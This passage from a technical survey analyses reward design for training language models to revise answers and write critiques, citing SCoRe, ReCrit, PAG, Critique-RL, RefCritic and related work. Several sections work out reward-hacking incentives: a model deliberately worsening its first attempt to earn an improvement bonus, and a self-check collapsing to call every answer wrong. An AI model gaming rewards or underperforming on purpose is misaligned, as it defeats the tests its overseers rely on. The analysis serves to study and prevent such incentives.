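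Training covered only one revision. When the researchers let the MATH model make ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off. With 32 solutions per problem and a majority vote, sampling 16 solutions and revising each once raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 points for sampling all 32 independently.

The ablations on MATH remove one part of the method at a time.

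| Training | First attempt | After revision | Gain from revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Removing either Stage I or the bonus roughly halves the gain from revising. On a test of 500 problems, the model gets nine fewer answers right without the bonus and fifteen fewer without Stage I. These differences are small and the table gives no error bars, so the results support both parts of the method but don't show which matters more. Replacing Stage II with STaR lowers accuracy on both attempts, even though the model has already been through Stage I.

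### The method on other models

In the 2025 re-implementation of SCoRe by Jiang and colleagues, the method matched direct two-turn training on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also tested two larger models. Each figure below is an average over 32 samples per problem.

| Model and test | Direct: first attempt | Direct: after revision | SCoRe: first attempt | SCoRe: after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 62.1% | 64.0% | 61.9% | 63.9% |
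| Llama3-8B, MATH | 33.3% | 35.4% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four maths tests | 35.8% | 36.9% | 34.8% | 37.4% |

SCoRe's final accuracy was slightly lower than direct training's on Llama and half a point higher on the 7B model. Most of that half point comes from one test, MinervaMath, where SCoRe led by 2.3 points. A larger gain from revision doesn't necessarily mean a better final answer. On Llama and the larger Qwen model, SCoRe gained more from revising than direct training did, but its first attempts were 1.3 and 1.0 points less accurate.

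The re-run differs from the original in several ways. It used PPO because Jiang and colleagues had found REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient method used for the original results, unstable in their setting. They set α to 1 and saw no improvement with 5 or 10, so giving the revision more weight apparently did not help these models. They also state that they applied no KL regularisation during reinforcement learning, and they mention no exception for SCoRe's Stage I. If Stage I ran without a KL penalty, nothing kept the first attempt close to the base model's, and the comparison is not a fair test of the original design.

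Before training, revising also lowered Gemini's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's by only 0.8 and Llama's by 2.1. Qwen and Llama therefore had far less to gain from learning to leave right answers alone, which accounted for most of SCoRe's improvement on MATH. The re-run is still good reason to doubt that the two stages and the bonus will beat direct training on a new model.

### A separate reward for each transition

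A designer can also assign a reward to each of the four outcomes directly. Only two differences between these rewards then matter for the revision. The incentive to repair a wrong first attempt is the reward for A minus the reward for C, and the incentive to preserve a right one is the reward for B minus the reward for D. SCoRe makes these incentives equal, but a designer who rewards each transition directly can set them separately.

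| Reward | A: repaired | B: preserved | C: still wrong | D: spoiled | Incentive to repair | Incentive to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SCoRe, revision's reward | 11 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 11 | 11 |
| ReCrit | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Structured Reasoning, if the model revises | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The ReCrit values come from *ReCrit* (2026), in which Xu, Zhou and colleagues train models to respond to criticism of their answers to science questions. After the first attempt, the model receives a short challenge, a neutral request to check its work, or a supportive comment. The system chooses the tone at random and reveals nothing about the answer, so the model can't learn simply to change its answer whenever someone objects. The researchers call outcome D sycophancy and penalise it as heavily as they reward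 a repair.

ReCrit gives more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a correct one. A model that could reliably repair its mistakes would therefore gain by getting the first attempt wrong, if the reward reached both attempts equally. ReCrit limits this incentive by assigning most of the credit to the second answer. Compared with the untrained models, average first-attempt accuracy on three science tests fell by 1.3 points for Qwen3.5-4B and rose by 1.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which doesn't look like the models generally learned to make deliberate errors.

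Accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5% on the 4B model and from 45.4% to 55.6% on the 9B model. GRPO with a final-answer reward reached 40.5% and 47.4%, respectively. The researchers also added ReCrit's components to the 9B model one at a time.

| Components added so far | After criticism | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
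| Final-answer reward | 45.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Reward by transition | 50.1% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Tuned transition weights | 51.2% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| More credit on the second answer | 53.0% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Finalisation module | 55.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The final-answer reward increased repairs and spoiled answers by about the same amount, so the two effects cancelled out. The reward by transition raised accuracy more than any other single change. The finalisation module is a separate model of the same size that reads the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. Xu and colleagues say its purpose is to make the output format consistent, but it also raised repairs by more than five points and nearly tripled the number of spoiled answers. The 53.0% reached without the module is therefore the fairest figure for the effect of the reward itself.

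Xu and colleagues attribute part of this success to greater variation in reward within each GRPO group. Some of that variation carries no information about how to revise. Suppose a group contains one A, which corrects a wrong answer, and three Bs, which keep a right one. All four final answers are right, so a final-answer reward would produce no update. ReCrit gives rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which GRPO converts to an advantage of about +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each B. The three Bs become less probable only because they began from right answers, although keeping those answers was correct. With plain subtraction of the group average, this effect stays close to zero over many samples, but it adds noise, and any of the effect that reaches the first attempt rewards a wrong first answer.

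The small penalty for staying wrong also seems to need tuning. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.5% to 5.1% of problems, but raising it to 0.4 sharply reduced repairs and increased spoiled answers. The researchers suggest that a heavy penalty makes the model change its answers without good reason. This would explain the spoiled answers, but the fall in repairs is harder to explain.

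One of ReCrit's time-saving measures also affects the reward. Once 75% of a batch has finished, ReCrit stops waiting, fills in each missing revision with a copy of the first attempt, and scores it as B or C. This cut the time per training step from 204 to 191 seconds and lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 55.6%. Stopping at 60% saved another nine seconds but lowered accuracy by two more points, probably because more of the training examples were copies.

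### Making an unnecessary revision costly

The rewards described so far are for models that always write a second answer. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer, judge its answer and revise only if it judges the answer wrong. Their first stage of reinforcement learning rewards the first attempt and the judgement, and leaves the revision out of the update. The second stage applies one GRPO advantage to the whole output, using a reward that combines final accuracy with a term that depends on the kind of revision.

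That term is −0.1 for a repair, −0.3 for a revision that stays wrong, and −0.5 for revising a right answer, whether or not the answer stays right. It is zero if the model doesn't revise. The paper's stated principles are to reward repairs and to penalise a spoiled answer more than a needless revision, but this term does neither. The ordering comes instead from the separate reward of 1 point for final accuracy. Excluding the reward for correct formatting, a right answer without revision earns 1, a repaired answer 0.9, and a right answer that the model needlessly revises 0.5.

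This removes the incentive to fail first, even though the first attempt shares the final reward, because no rollout with a wrong first attempt can earn as much as a right answer left alone. But it also discourages the model from trying to fix wrong answers. After a wrong first attempt, a revision with success rate q earns 0.9q − 0.3(1 − q) on average, compared with zero for stopping, so revising earns more only if q is above 25%. Even SCoRe fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers on MATH, and a model with that success rate would earn more under this reward by stopping.

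The model also has to decide whether to revise without knowing if its first attempt is right. Suppose its revisions fix half of its wrong answers and never make a right answer wrong. Revising is then worthwhile only if the first attempt has less than a 37.5% chance of being right.

Average accuracy over eight tests was 48.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 46.6% for ordinary GRPO. On Qwen2.5-3B it was 39.8% compared with 39.0%, and on Llama3.1-8B it was 34.3% compared with 31.6%. Adding supervised training before GRPO narrowed the difference on Llama to less than a percentage point. On the 3B model, outputs for MATH problems were up to about half as long as with the other methods, as expected when the reward penalizes every revision. Han and colleagues also found that training in two stages beat a single stage rewarded only for the final answer. The two setups differ in both reward and schedule,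 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the revision term.

### Improvement on a graded scale

With a binary checker, an answer can only improve by going from wrong to right. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a task where answers can also be partly right. Their model sees a chart, writes Python code to reproduce it, and then sees either the rendered image or an error message before it revises. The reward combines correct formatting, a comparison of chart elements such as text and colour, and a similarity score from a larger model. They included the similarity score because the element comparison alone gave full marks to a chart with overlapping text.

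Writing R₁ and R₂ for the graded scores, they consider a reward for the whole rollout of the form

R₂ + w R₁ + η · [1 if R₂ > R₁, otherwise 0]

The last term adds the same bonus η for any improvement, however small. Suppose the model can score 0.80 on both attempts. If it lowers its first score to 0.79, it loses 0.01w and gains η. If both attempts receive this reward, the model therefore has a strong incentive to do slightly worse on the first attempt on purpose. With a bonus of α(R₂ − R₁), the same change would add only 0.01α.

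Tang and colleagues found that setting w to zero and calculating the reward only at the final turn worked best. The first stage of their training optimises only the revision, and the second gives both attempts the same advantage. They therefore encourage correction mainly through the order of training, as SCoRe does in Stage I, and end with the shared final reward that led to collapse in other settings. Unlike the models in those settings, theirs has the benefit of receiving its first program's output.

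A graded score also shows where improvement comes from. Before training their own model, Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B and found that revising raised its average score by 1.5 points. The share of programs that ran rose by 10.7 percentage points, but the average score fell by 1.03 points among charts that rendered both times, so the overall gain came from fixing crashes. Their trained model also improved the charts that rendered both times.

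## Giving credit to critiques and self-checks

The checker can't score a critique directly, but training can still reward a critique when it correctly judges whether the attempt is right, or when the revision that follows is right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, call these two qualities discriminability and helpfulness.

A critique can be correct without being very useful for revision. In the earlier remainder problem, "This is wrong, check your arithmetic" has the right verdict but gives the model little information about how to fix its answer.

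### What a verdict reward can teach

Rewarding a critique's verdict takes little compute, because the checker has already marked the attempt right or wrong and the model doesn't have to generate a revision. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trains a coding model on critiques, rewarding only the verdict, and mixes this with ordinary reinforcement learning on solutions.

But a verdict has only two possible values. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that random guessing is right half the time, so many critiques with faulty reasoning earn full reward. Suppose a model finds the real error in 40% of wrong attempts and guesses the verdict at random on the rest. Its verdict is then right on 70% of the wrong attempts, and three in seven of the rewarded critiques are lucky guesses.

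Verdict accuracy also depends on how many of the attempts are right. If 80% are right, a model can score 80% by approving everything. The share of right answers the model accepts and the share of wrong answers it flags are therefore more informative.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write a short critique after each reasoning step. The checker can score only the verdict on the final answer. The method computes a separate GRPO advantage for that verdict and applies it only to the critique tokens. The answer reward applies to every token, including the critiques, because a critique can influence later steps. Averaged over five maths tests, the verdict reward raised the share of wrong answers the model flagged from 21.2% to 42.6%, but lowered the share of right answers it accepted from 95.7% to 89.8%. The trained model solved 48.4%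 of problems when it wrote critiques at test time and 48.5% when it didn't.

### PAG and its turn-level discount of zero

In PAG, which Jiang and colleagues developed, the model revises its answer only if it judges the answer wrong in a self-check. The model first writes an attempt. It then receives a fixed instruction to check the solution step by step, explain any mistake, and end with "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". If it writes "correct", the exchange ends. The main experiments allow two attempts, so the longest exchange has three turns.

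Each correct attempt and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. The revision also receives the improvement bonus described earlier, with α = 1. The turn-level discount is zero, so each turn's tokens are trained only on that turn's reward. A self-check that correctly flags an error earns 1 whether or not the revision succeeds.

PAG also changes how PPO normalises its advantages. PPO usually rescales all advantages in a batch together to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose attempts and self-checks contribute equally many advantages, all centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.2. Rescaling them together changes these standard deviations to about 1.34 and 0.45, so the attempts dominate the update. PAG rescales each role separately, which gives both a standard deviation of 1.

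### Why the self-check called every answer wrong

Jiang and colleagues also trained a version in which advantages flowed back across turns. The model came to call every answer wrong, so the share of right answers it accepted fell to zero and the share of wrong answers it flagged rose to one. They explain that the reward for the revision also reached the self-check, so the model could be rewarded for a false verdict.

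We can show how with a short calculation that leaves out the bonus and counts the revision's reward in full. As before, p is the chance that the revision is right after a right attempt, and q is the chance that it is right after a wrong one.

| Attempt | Return for "correct" | Return for "wrong" | Value of an honest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | p | 1 − p |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 + q | 1 + q |

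On a right answer, a true verdict earns 1 and ends the exchange. A false one earns nothing itself but buys another attempt, which is right with probability p. A model that can usually reproduce its right answer has a p close to 1, so honesty is worth almost nothing there. On a wrong answer, it is worth more than 1. (The bonus would double 1 − p, which still vanishes as p approaches 1.)

Honesty never has a negative value in this table, so a model that always knew whether its answer was right would stay honest. The trouble comes from uncertainty. If the model gives its attempt a probability b of being right, "correct" has an expected return of b and "wrong" has one of bp + (1 − b)(1 + q). "Correct" pays better only if

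b > (1 + q) / (2 + q − p)

With Gemini's rates before training, p = 0.70 and q = 0.10, the model should approve an answer only when it is at least 79% sure the answer is correct. With p = 0.95, the threshold is 96%. With a discount of zero, the threshold is 50% for any p and q. Once the model hardly ever writes "correct", training has few samples from which to learn when that verdict is the better choice.

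The same kind of calculation helps explain the opposite collapse, described earlier, in which the model approved everything because only its last output earned a reward. In that setting, the model gets no reward for correctly saying "wrong" unless the revision then succeeds. The expected return for "wrong" is therefore bp + (1 − b)q, and with Gemini's rates the model should flag an answer only when it is less than 25% sure that the answer is correct. Both rewards include the revision's success, but they bias the verdict in opposite directions.

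### PAG's results

PAG reached a final accuracy of 65.2% on MATH with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 36.7% with Llama3-8B. On the larger Qwen model, it averaged 38.3% over four maths tests. These figures are 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than those from direct two-attempt training. Jiang and colleagues describe PAG as the best method on every test for the larger model, but SCoRe scored half a point higher on MinervaMath in their table. On Llama, revision added 1.6 points under PAG and 2.1 under direct training, so PAG's lead came from better first attempts.

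The change in the self-check was much larger. The table covers the models' own answers to MATH problems.

| Model | Verdicts that were right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 30.3% | 52.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SCoRe | 8.2% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PAG | 81.7% | 91.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 47.5% | 57.8% | 14.3% |
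| Qwen2.5-7B, SCoRe | 62.5% | 74.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAG | 90.7% | 94.2% | 76.4% |

Guessing would get about half of the verdicts right, but several models in the table score far lower, most likely because many of their outputs contained no verdict in the required form. Part of the smaller model's 50-point rise therefore probably comes from learning the format. Still, flagging two thirds of wrong answers while accepting nine tenths of right ones requires an ability to tell them apart.

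The better judgement led to few repairs. The smaller model answered 62.2% of problems correctly on its first attempt. It correctly flagged an error on about 25% of all problems and falsely flagged a right answer on another 5.5%. Its final accuracy was 3.0 points higher than its first-attempt accuracy. If the model kept every right answer it had falsely flagged, it repaired only 12% of the errors it found. If it changed all of them to wrong answers, which is unlikely, it repaired about a third. So revision, which the self-check's reward ignores, was by then weaker than the self-check.

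Jiang and colleagues also trained a 1.5B model only to judge attempts. It scored 78.1 on a set of maths solutions from RewardBench, a public test of judging ability, compared with 78.5 for PAG, so PAG's self-check gains very little from the rest of the training. Reaching 78.1 required training on fresh attempts from the current model; training on a fixed set written by the original model gave only 72.0. Training on judgements alone also made the model's own answers more accurate, though less so than PAG did.

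The other ablations on the 1.5B model made little difference. Final accuracy was 64.7% with neither the bonus nor separate normalisation, 64.4% with the bonus alone, 64.7% with normalisation alone, and 65.2% with both. Half a point is two or three of the 500 test problems. Revising only after a "wrong" verdict mattered more. A version that always revised soon stopped changing its answers, much like direct two-attempt training. The self-check becomes less important with more attempts at test time. Across eight attempts, a PAG model that skipped its self-checks came close to one that used them.

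### Rewarding only the revision

PAG gives a verdict of "wrong" the same reward whether the explanation finds the mistake or invents one. Rewarding the critique by the success of the revision would favour the better explanation, and this can work when a separate model writes the critiques. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for code. Its method, CTRL, trains a critique model to maximise how often a fixed generator corrects its programs. Because the generator doesn't change, an increase in its success must come from better critiques or from chance. With repeated rounds of critique and revision, the paper reports relative improvements of up to 106.1% on difficult coding tests, which could mean a rise from 10% to 20.6%. The critiques also helped generators stronger than the one used in training.

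Xi and colleagues got worse results from this kind of reward in maths. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems and follow critiques, then froze it and trained a second model to criticise its solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tried three rewards, each based only on whether the attempt and the revision were correct.

| Reward | Repaired | Preserved | Still wrong | Spoiled |
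|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision's score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in score | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Correction reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the first two rewards, the critique model became too cautious: it spoiled fewer right answers but was not much better at getting errors fixed. As with SCoRe's bonus, subtracting the first attempt's score leaves the average gradient unchanged, so one would expect the two rewards to produce similar behaviour. The correction reward made the critique model too aggressive, leading to more repairs but not effectively reducing the number of spoiled answers. Under all three rewards, the model got better at judging either right attempts or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

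Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards target helpfulness but not the accuracy of the verdict. A simple model supports this. Suppose the generator keeps its answer when a critique approves it. When a critique says "wrong", the generator makes a fraction d of right answers wrong and corrects a fraction q of wrong ones. Under the first two rewards, an honest verdict raises the expected reward by d on a right attempt and by q on a wrong one. If errors are hard to correct, q is small, and the critique model loses little reward by approving everything. The correction reward reduces the gain from honesty on right attempts to 0.2d. If d and q are equal, the critique model should then say "wrong" unless it is at least 83% sure that the attempt is right.

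### Teaching the verdict before the advice

Xi and colleagues' method, Critique-RL, trains a critique model in two stages. Stage I rewards the model only for a correct verdict on the whole solution, although it also has to judge each step. Stage II adds the revision's score as a reward, keeps the verdict reward at a weight of 0.2, and uses a KL penalty to hold the model close to where Stage I left it. A correct verdict in Stage II therefore receives at least 0.2 on every attempt, even when the generator would have ignored the critique.

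The table gives results on MATH, with a baseline that Xi and colleagues trained using CTRL's revision-based reward.

| Critique model | 3B: after revision | 3B: right verdicts | 7B: after revision | 7B: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Supervised training only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

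Compared with supervised training, CTRL's reward improved the verdicts by only three or four points, while Critique-RL improved them by 16 to 18. Critique-RL's lead in final accuracy was smaller, and much of the gain over using no critique came from supervised training. The generators were also fairly weak, which left many errors for a critique to catch. On AQuA, a multiple-choice maths test, the 7B critique model raised accuracy by only 2.4 points.

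The ablations on the 3B model show what each reward contributes.

| Training | MATH: after revision | MATH: right verdicts | AQuA: after revision | AQuA: right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both, with no verdict reward or KL penalty in Stage II | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |

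On MATH, Stage I alone gave more accurate verdicts than CTRL (78.7% versus 69.3%), but final accuracy was about the same, so a more accurate verdict doesn't guarantee a better revision. Stage II alone came within a point of the full method on MATH, perhaps because it already includes a verdict reward. If the one-stage versions trained for only 500 steps instead of 1,000, that may partly explain why they did worse than the full method. The evidence is therefore stronger for using both rewards than for running the stages in this order.

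Xi and colleagues also tested the methods using the answer key to decide which attempts needed revision. Critique-RL still did better than the others, so its advantage comes from giving better advice as well as from judging more accurately which attempts are wrong.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) borrows the two-stage order for a model that builds web pages. Its critique model judges each explicit requirement separately and suggests repairs. In the first stage, the reward depends only on those judgements, so an improved page can't make up for a false diagnosis. The effect on the next version of the page counts only in the second stage. Judging requirements separately also makes guessing less likely to earn reward, since a guesser would get ten independent verdicts right about once in a thousand tries.

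### When a right verdict doesn't help

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, give direct evidence that correct verdicts can come with unhelpful advice. They used supervised training to teach two 14-billion-parameter models to criticise maths solutions, then tested them on attempts at AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The training examples had all passed a filter for correct verdicts, but the resulting critiques often reached those verdicts through faulty reasoning or gave vague advice.

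The 80.6% is less impressive than it looks because Qwen solved only 14.4% of these problems. If the tested solutions had the same mix of right and wrong answers, a critique model could score about 86% by calling them all wrong. The result is more convincing for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which solved 49.2%. Supervised training raised its share of right verdicts from 71.5% to 78.9%, but accuracy after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

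RefCritic therefore adds a second reward to the 1 that a critique earns for a correct verdict. When the critique correctly marks an attempt as wrong, the generator writes eight revisions, and the critique also earns the fraction that are correct, multiplied by a weight λ. A critique that marks a correct answer as wrong earns nothing, even if the generator then gives the same answer again. This closes the loophole that made PAG's self-check collapse when credit was passed between turns.

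Some bias towards "wrong" remains, because an accurate verdict of "wrong" can earn up to 2 and an accurate verdict of "correct" only 1. If revisions succeed at rate u and λ is 1, the critique model should approve an attempt only when its confidence that the attempt is correct exceeds (1 + u)/(2 + u). This threshold is 52% when one revision in ten succeeds, and never more than 67%. Under the leaking reward in PAG, it could approach 100%.

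Training began with λ = 0, because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, and then switched to λ = 1. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy after it revised the solutions that the critique model labeled wrong.

| Training of the critique model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Supervised only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
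| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both include a second phase of training. Rewarding revisions added 1.3 to 2.1 points. The verdict reward alone had already added 4.6 to 7.0 points over supervised training, so it also taught the model to give more useful advice. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the average critique grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. A model that has to work through a solution to judge it will often find the mistake, and can then point it out in the critique.

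On the distilled DeepSeek model, the second phase raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and lowered it by 0.7 and 0.1 on the other two tests. Outcome credit is useful for a critique, but these results don't suggest it can replace a reward for the verdict.

### How many revisions to sample for each critique

A single revision is a poor measure of a critique. If the critique leads to a right revision half the time, its reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over m independent revisions reduces this to

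√( u(1 − u) / m )

For eight revisions and a success rate of 0.5, the standard error of a critique's score is about 0.18, which is still large compared with the differences training has to detect. Suppose one critique leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%. With eight revisions each, the better critique scores higher 72% of the time, ties 14% of the time, and scores lower 14% of the time. With one revision each, it scores higher only 36% of the time, and the two tie in almost half of cases.

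A reward based on one revision is still right on average, so training on more problems could also reduce the noise. Sampling several revisions of the same attempt is a simple form of branching, but it takes a lot of compute. RefCritic samples eight critiques per solution, which can require 64 revisions.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, extend this idea to tasks without an answer key, such as dialogue and summarisation. Their method, RCO, defines a critique's utility as the probability that a revision written after it is preferred to the original response. They sample five revisions for each critique, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compares each one with the original in both orders. This gives ten judgements per critique, each scored 1 if the revision wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. Because the ten judgements cover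 only five independent revisions, the standard error at a utility of 0.5 could be as high as 0.22, rather than the 0.16 that ten independent comparisons would give.

RCO doesn't use PPO or GRPO. It collects four critiques from each critique model for every response in advance and trains the model to minimise the square of

log( new probability of the critique / old probability ) + log Z − utility / β

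Z is the average of exp(utility / β) over the critiques of the same response, so log Z works as a baseline. A critique of a poor response therefore gets no advantage just because almost any revision would be an improvement. The parameter β controls how far the probabilities move. If the four utilities are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the best critique becomes 43% more probable, the worst becomes 36% less probable, and the other two hardly change.

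Yu and colleagues compared RCO with training on direct preferences, where the judge reads two critiques and picks the better one. They tested both on five critique models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Average utility was 70.7% before training, 73.3% after training on direct preferences, and 81.0% after RCO. Evidently, a critique that a judge prefers does not always lead to a better revision. But utility measures how often a revision wins, not by how much, and GPT-4's average rating of the revised responses rose by only about 0.4 on a ten-point scale.

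### Crediting only what the critique changed

A revision may succeed for reasons unrelated to the critique. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by rewarding advice only for changes in correctness. The task is to detect sarcasm in posts that combine images and text. The critique model scores the first answer 0, 1 or 2 and earns up to 1 point if the score matches the answer's correctness. Its advice earns +1 if the revision corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise, so generic comments on an answer that was already right earn nothing.

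With the full reward, F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 83.1 after revision on the main test. It fell to 82.2 without the reward for the score and to 82.6 without the reward for the advice. Removing the reward for correct formatting gave 82.4, so these differences are weak evidence of which part matters more. The comparison with other kinds of revision is clearer. The first answer scored 81.1, revising without a critique lowered this to 75.9, and using a critique model trained only with supervision raised it to 81.5. On posts from a different website, however, revision with the full method lowered F1 from 84.8 to 83.7.

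Sarcasm detection is also an unusually easy setting for critiques. There are only two possible answers, so a critique that correctly marks one as wrong also reveals the right one. In maths, the generator still has to find the right answer after such a critique.

For multi-step coding agents, *RIPPLE* (2026) keeps the shared final reward but restricts which critiques can receive it. A fixed judge model is given the critique, the actions that followed and the change in test results, and classifies whether the critique plausibly caused an improvement. That judgment and two other signals determine whether an attempted recovery was valid. Valid recoveries can inherit a positive advantage from a successful rollout but never a negative one from a failed rollout, while invalid recoveries can inherit only the negative advantage.

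This method prevents a useless critique from being reinforced just because its rollout happened to succeed, but the update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected final reward. It can only make recoveries judged valid more probable, even when they have no effect on the final result, so training depends heavily on the judge. Like ordinary GRPO, it also gets no training signal from a group in which every rollout receives the same final reward.

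## Multi-turn GRPO: comparing like turns and passing reward back

GRPO evaluates an output by comparing its reward with those of other outputs. When the model writes one answer per problem, the group is naturally the answers sampled for that problem. With several turns, a revision can be compared with the other revisions for the problem, with the outputs from every turn, or only with other revisions of the same first attempt. The reward for a first attempt can be its own score alone, or it can also include part of the rewards from later turns.

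mtGRPO and MT-GRPO are different algorithms from different papers, and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses "MT-GRPO" for a third algorithm, which gives every turn the same advantage.

### A separate comparison for each turn

*MTDrive* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to plan a car's path over the next four seconds. A simulator lists the points where the path would leave the road or come too close to another vehicle, and the model writes a new path, for up to six turns. Every path gets a graded score, weighted 80% for driving quality and 20% for correct format.

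Their method, mtGRPO, compares each turn with the same turn in the other rollouts. For turn j of rollout i, the advantage is

Âᵢⱼ = (rᵢⱼ − mean of turn j's rewards) / (standard deviation of turn j's rewards)

If the checker scores both attempts in rollouts A to D, the first attempts get −1, +1, −1 and +1, and the revisions get +1, +1, −1 and −1. A's wrong first attempt is no longer rewarded for the revision that fixed it, and D's correct first attempt is no longer penalized for the revision that spoiled it. No reward passes from the revision back to the first attempt, as in PAG, which sets the discount to zero.

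The researchers compared three versions, all starting from the same supervised model, which scored 88.1 on a driving benchmark.

| Credit | Overall score | Staying on the road | Progress along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all turns' rewards, shared | 94.2 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Each turn compared with the same turn | 95.2 | 98.9 | 90.6 |
| Comparison across turns | 96.2 | 98.2 | 93.5 |

Most of the improvement came from using reinforcement learning at all, and the choice of credit assignment method added at most two points. Unlike the version in the formula, the best version normalises across turns within the group, which apparently means pooling the rewards of all turns. The table has no error bars, so a one-point difference may not mean much.

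Pooling may help because it sets the scale using the larger differences elsewhere in the exchange, though Li and colleagues don't test this. After several corrections, most paths are good. If seven score 0.96 and one scores 0.95, dividing by that turn's tiny standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1.

### Adding the final outcome to a turn's own score

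Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, keep a separate comparison for each turn and also pass later results back. Their MT-GRPO computes an intermediate advantage Aᴵ for every turn but the last, and an outcome advantage Aᴼ from the final rewards. In an exchange of K turns, turn k receives

Aₖ = Aᴵₖ + α Aᴵₖ₊₁ + … + α^(K−1−k) Aᴵ_(K−1) + α^(K−k) Aᴼ

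where α, between 0 and 1, works as a turn-level discount. With two turns, this is Aᴵ + α Aᴼ for the first and Aᴼ for the second. Treating the first attempt's score as the intermediate reward, α = 1 gives the first attempts of A to D advantages of 0, +2, −2 and 0. A wrong attempt that the model repaired and a right one that it spoiled then count the same. With α = 0.4 the values are −0.6, +1.4, −1.4 and +0.6, which restores the preference for right first attempts.

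In the GRPO experiments, a Qwen2.5-7B model searched Wikipedia in the first turn and answered a trivia question in the second, so the experiments don't test revision directly.

| Training | Search results (maximum 0.5) | Exact match of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 0.28 | 15.6% |
| Final reward only, shared | 0 | 0% |
| All rewards added together, shared | 0.37 | 33.5% |
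| MT-GRPO | 0.39 | 50.1% |

After training on the final reward alone, the model no longer made successful searches or gave right answers. The last two rows are more informative because they use the same kinds of reward and differ in how training distributes it. MT-GRPO's searches were slightly better than the shared version's, and its answers were much better. In the shared version, a good search also reinforces whatever answer follows it. MT-GRPO trains the answer on the final reward alone, which may account for much of the gain.

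The intermediate advantage is meant to compare actions taken from the same state, so the method has to sample G actions at every turn except the last. For K turns, this takes G^(K−1) rollouts per problem. With G = 8, that is 8 rollouts for two turns, 64 for three and 512 for four. Every rollout in a group must also have the same number of turns, so the model can't stop early when it judges its answer correct.

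### Discounted credit in Kevin

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trains a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. After each attempt, the model receives feedback on whether the kernel compiled, whether its output was correct and how fast it ran. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's.

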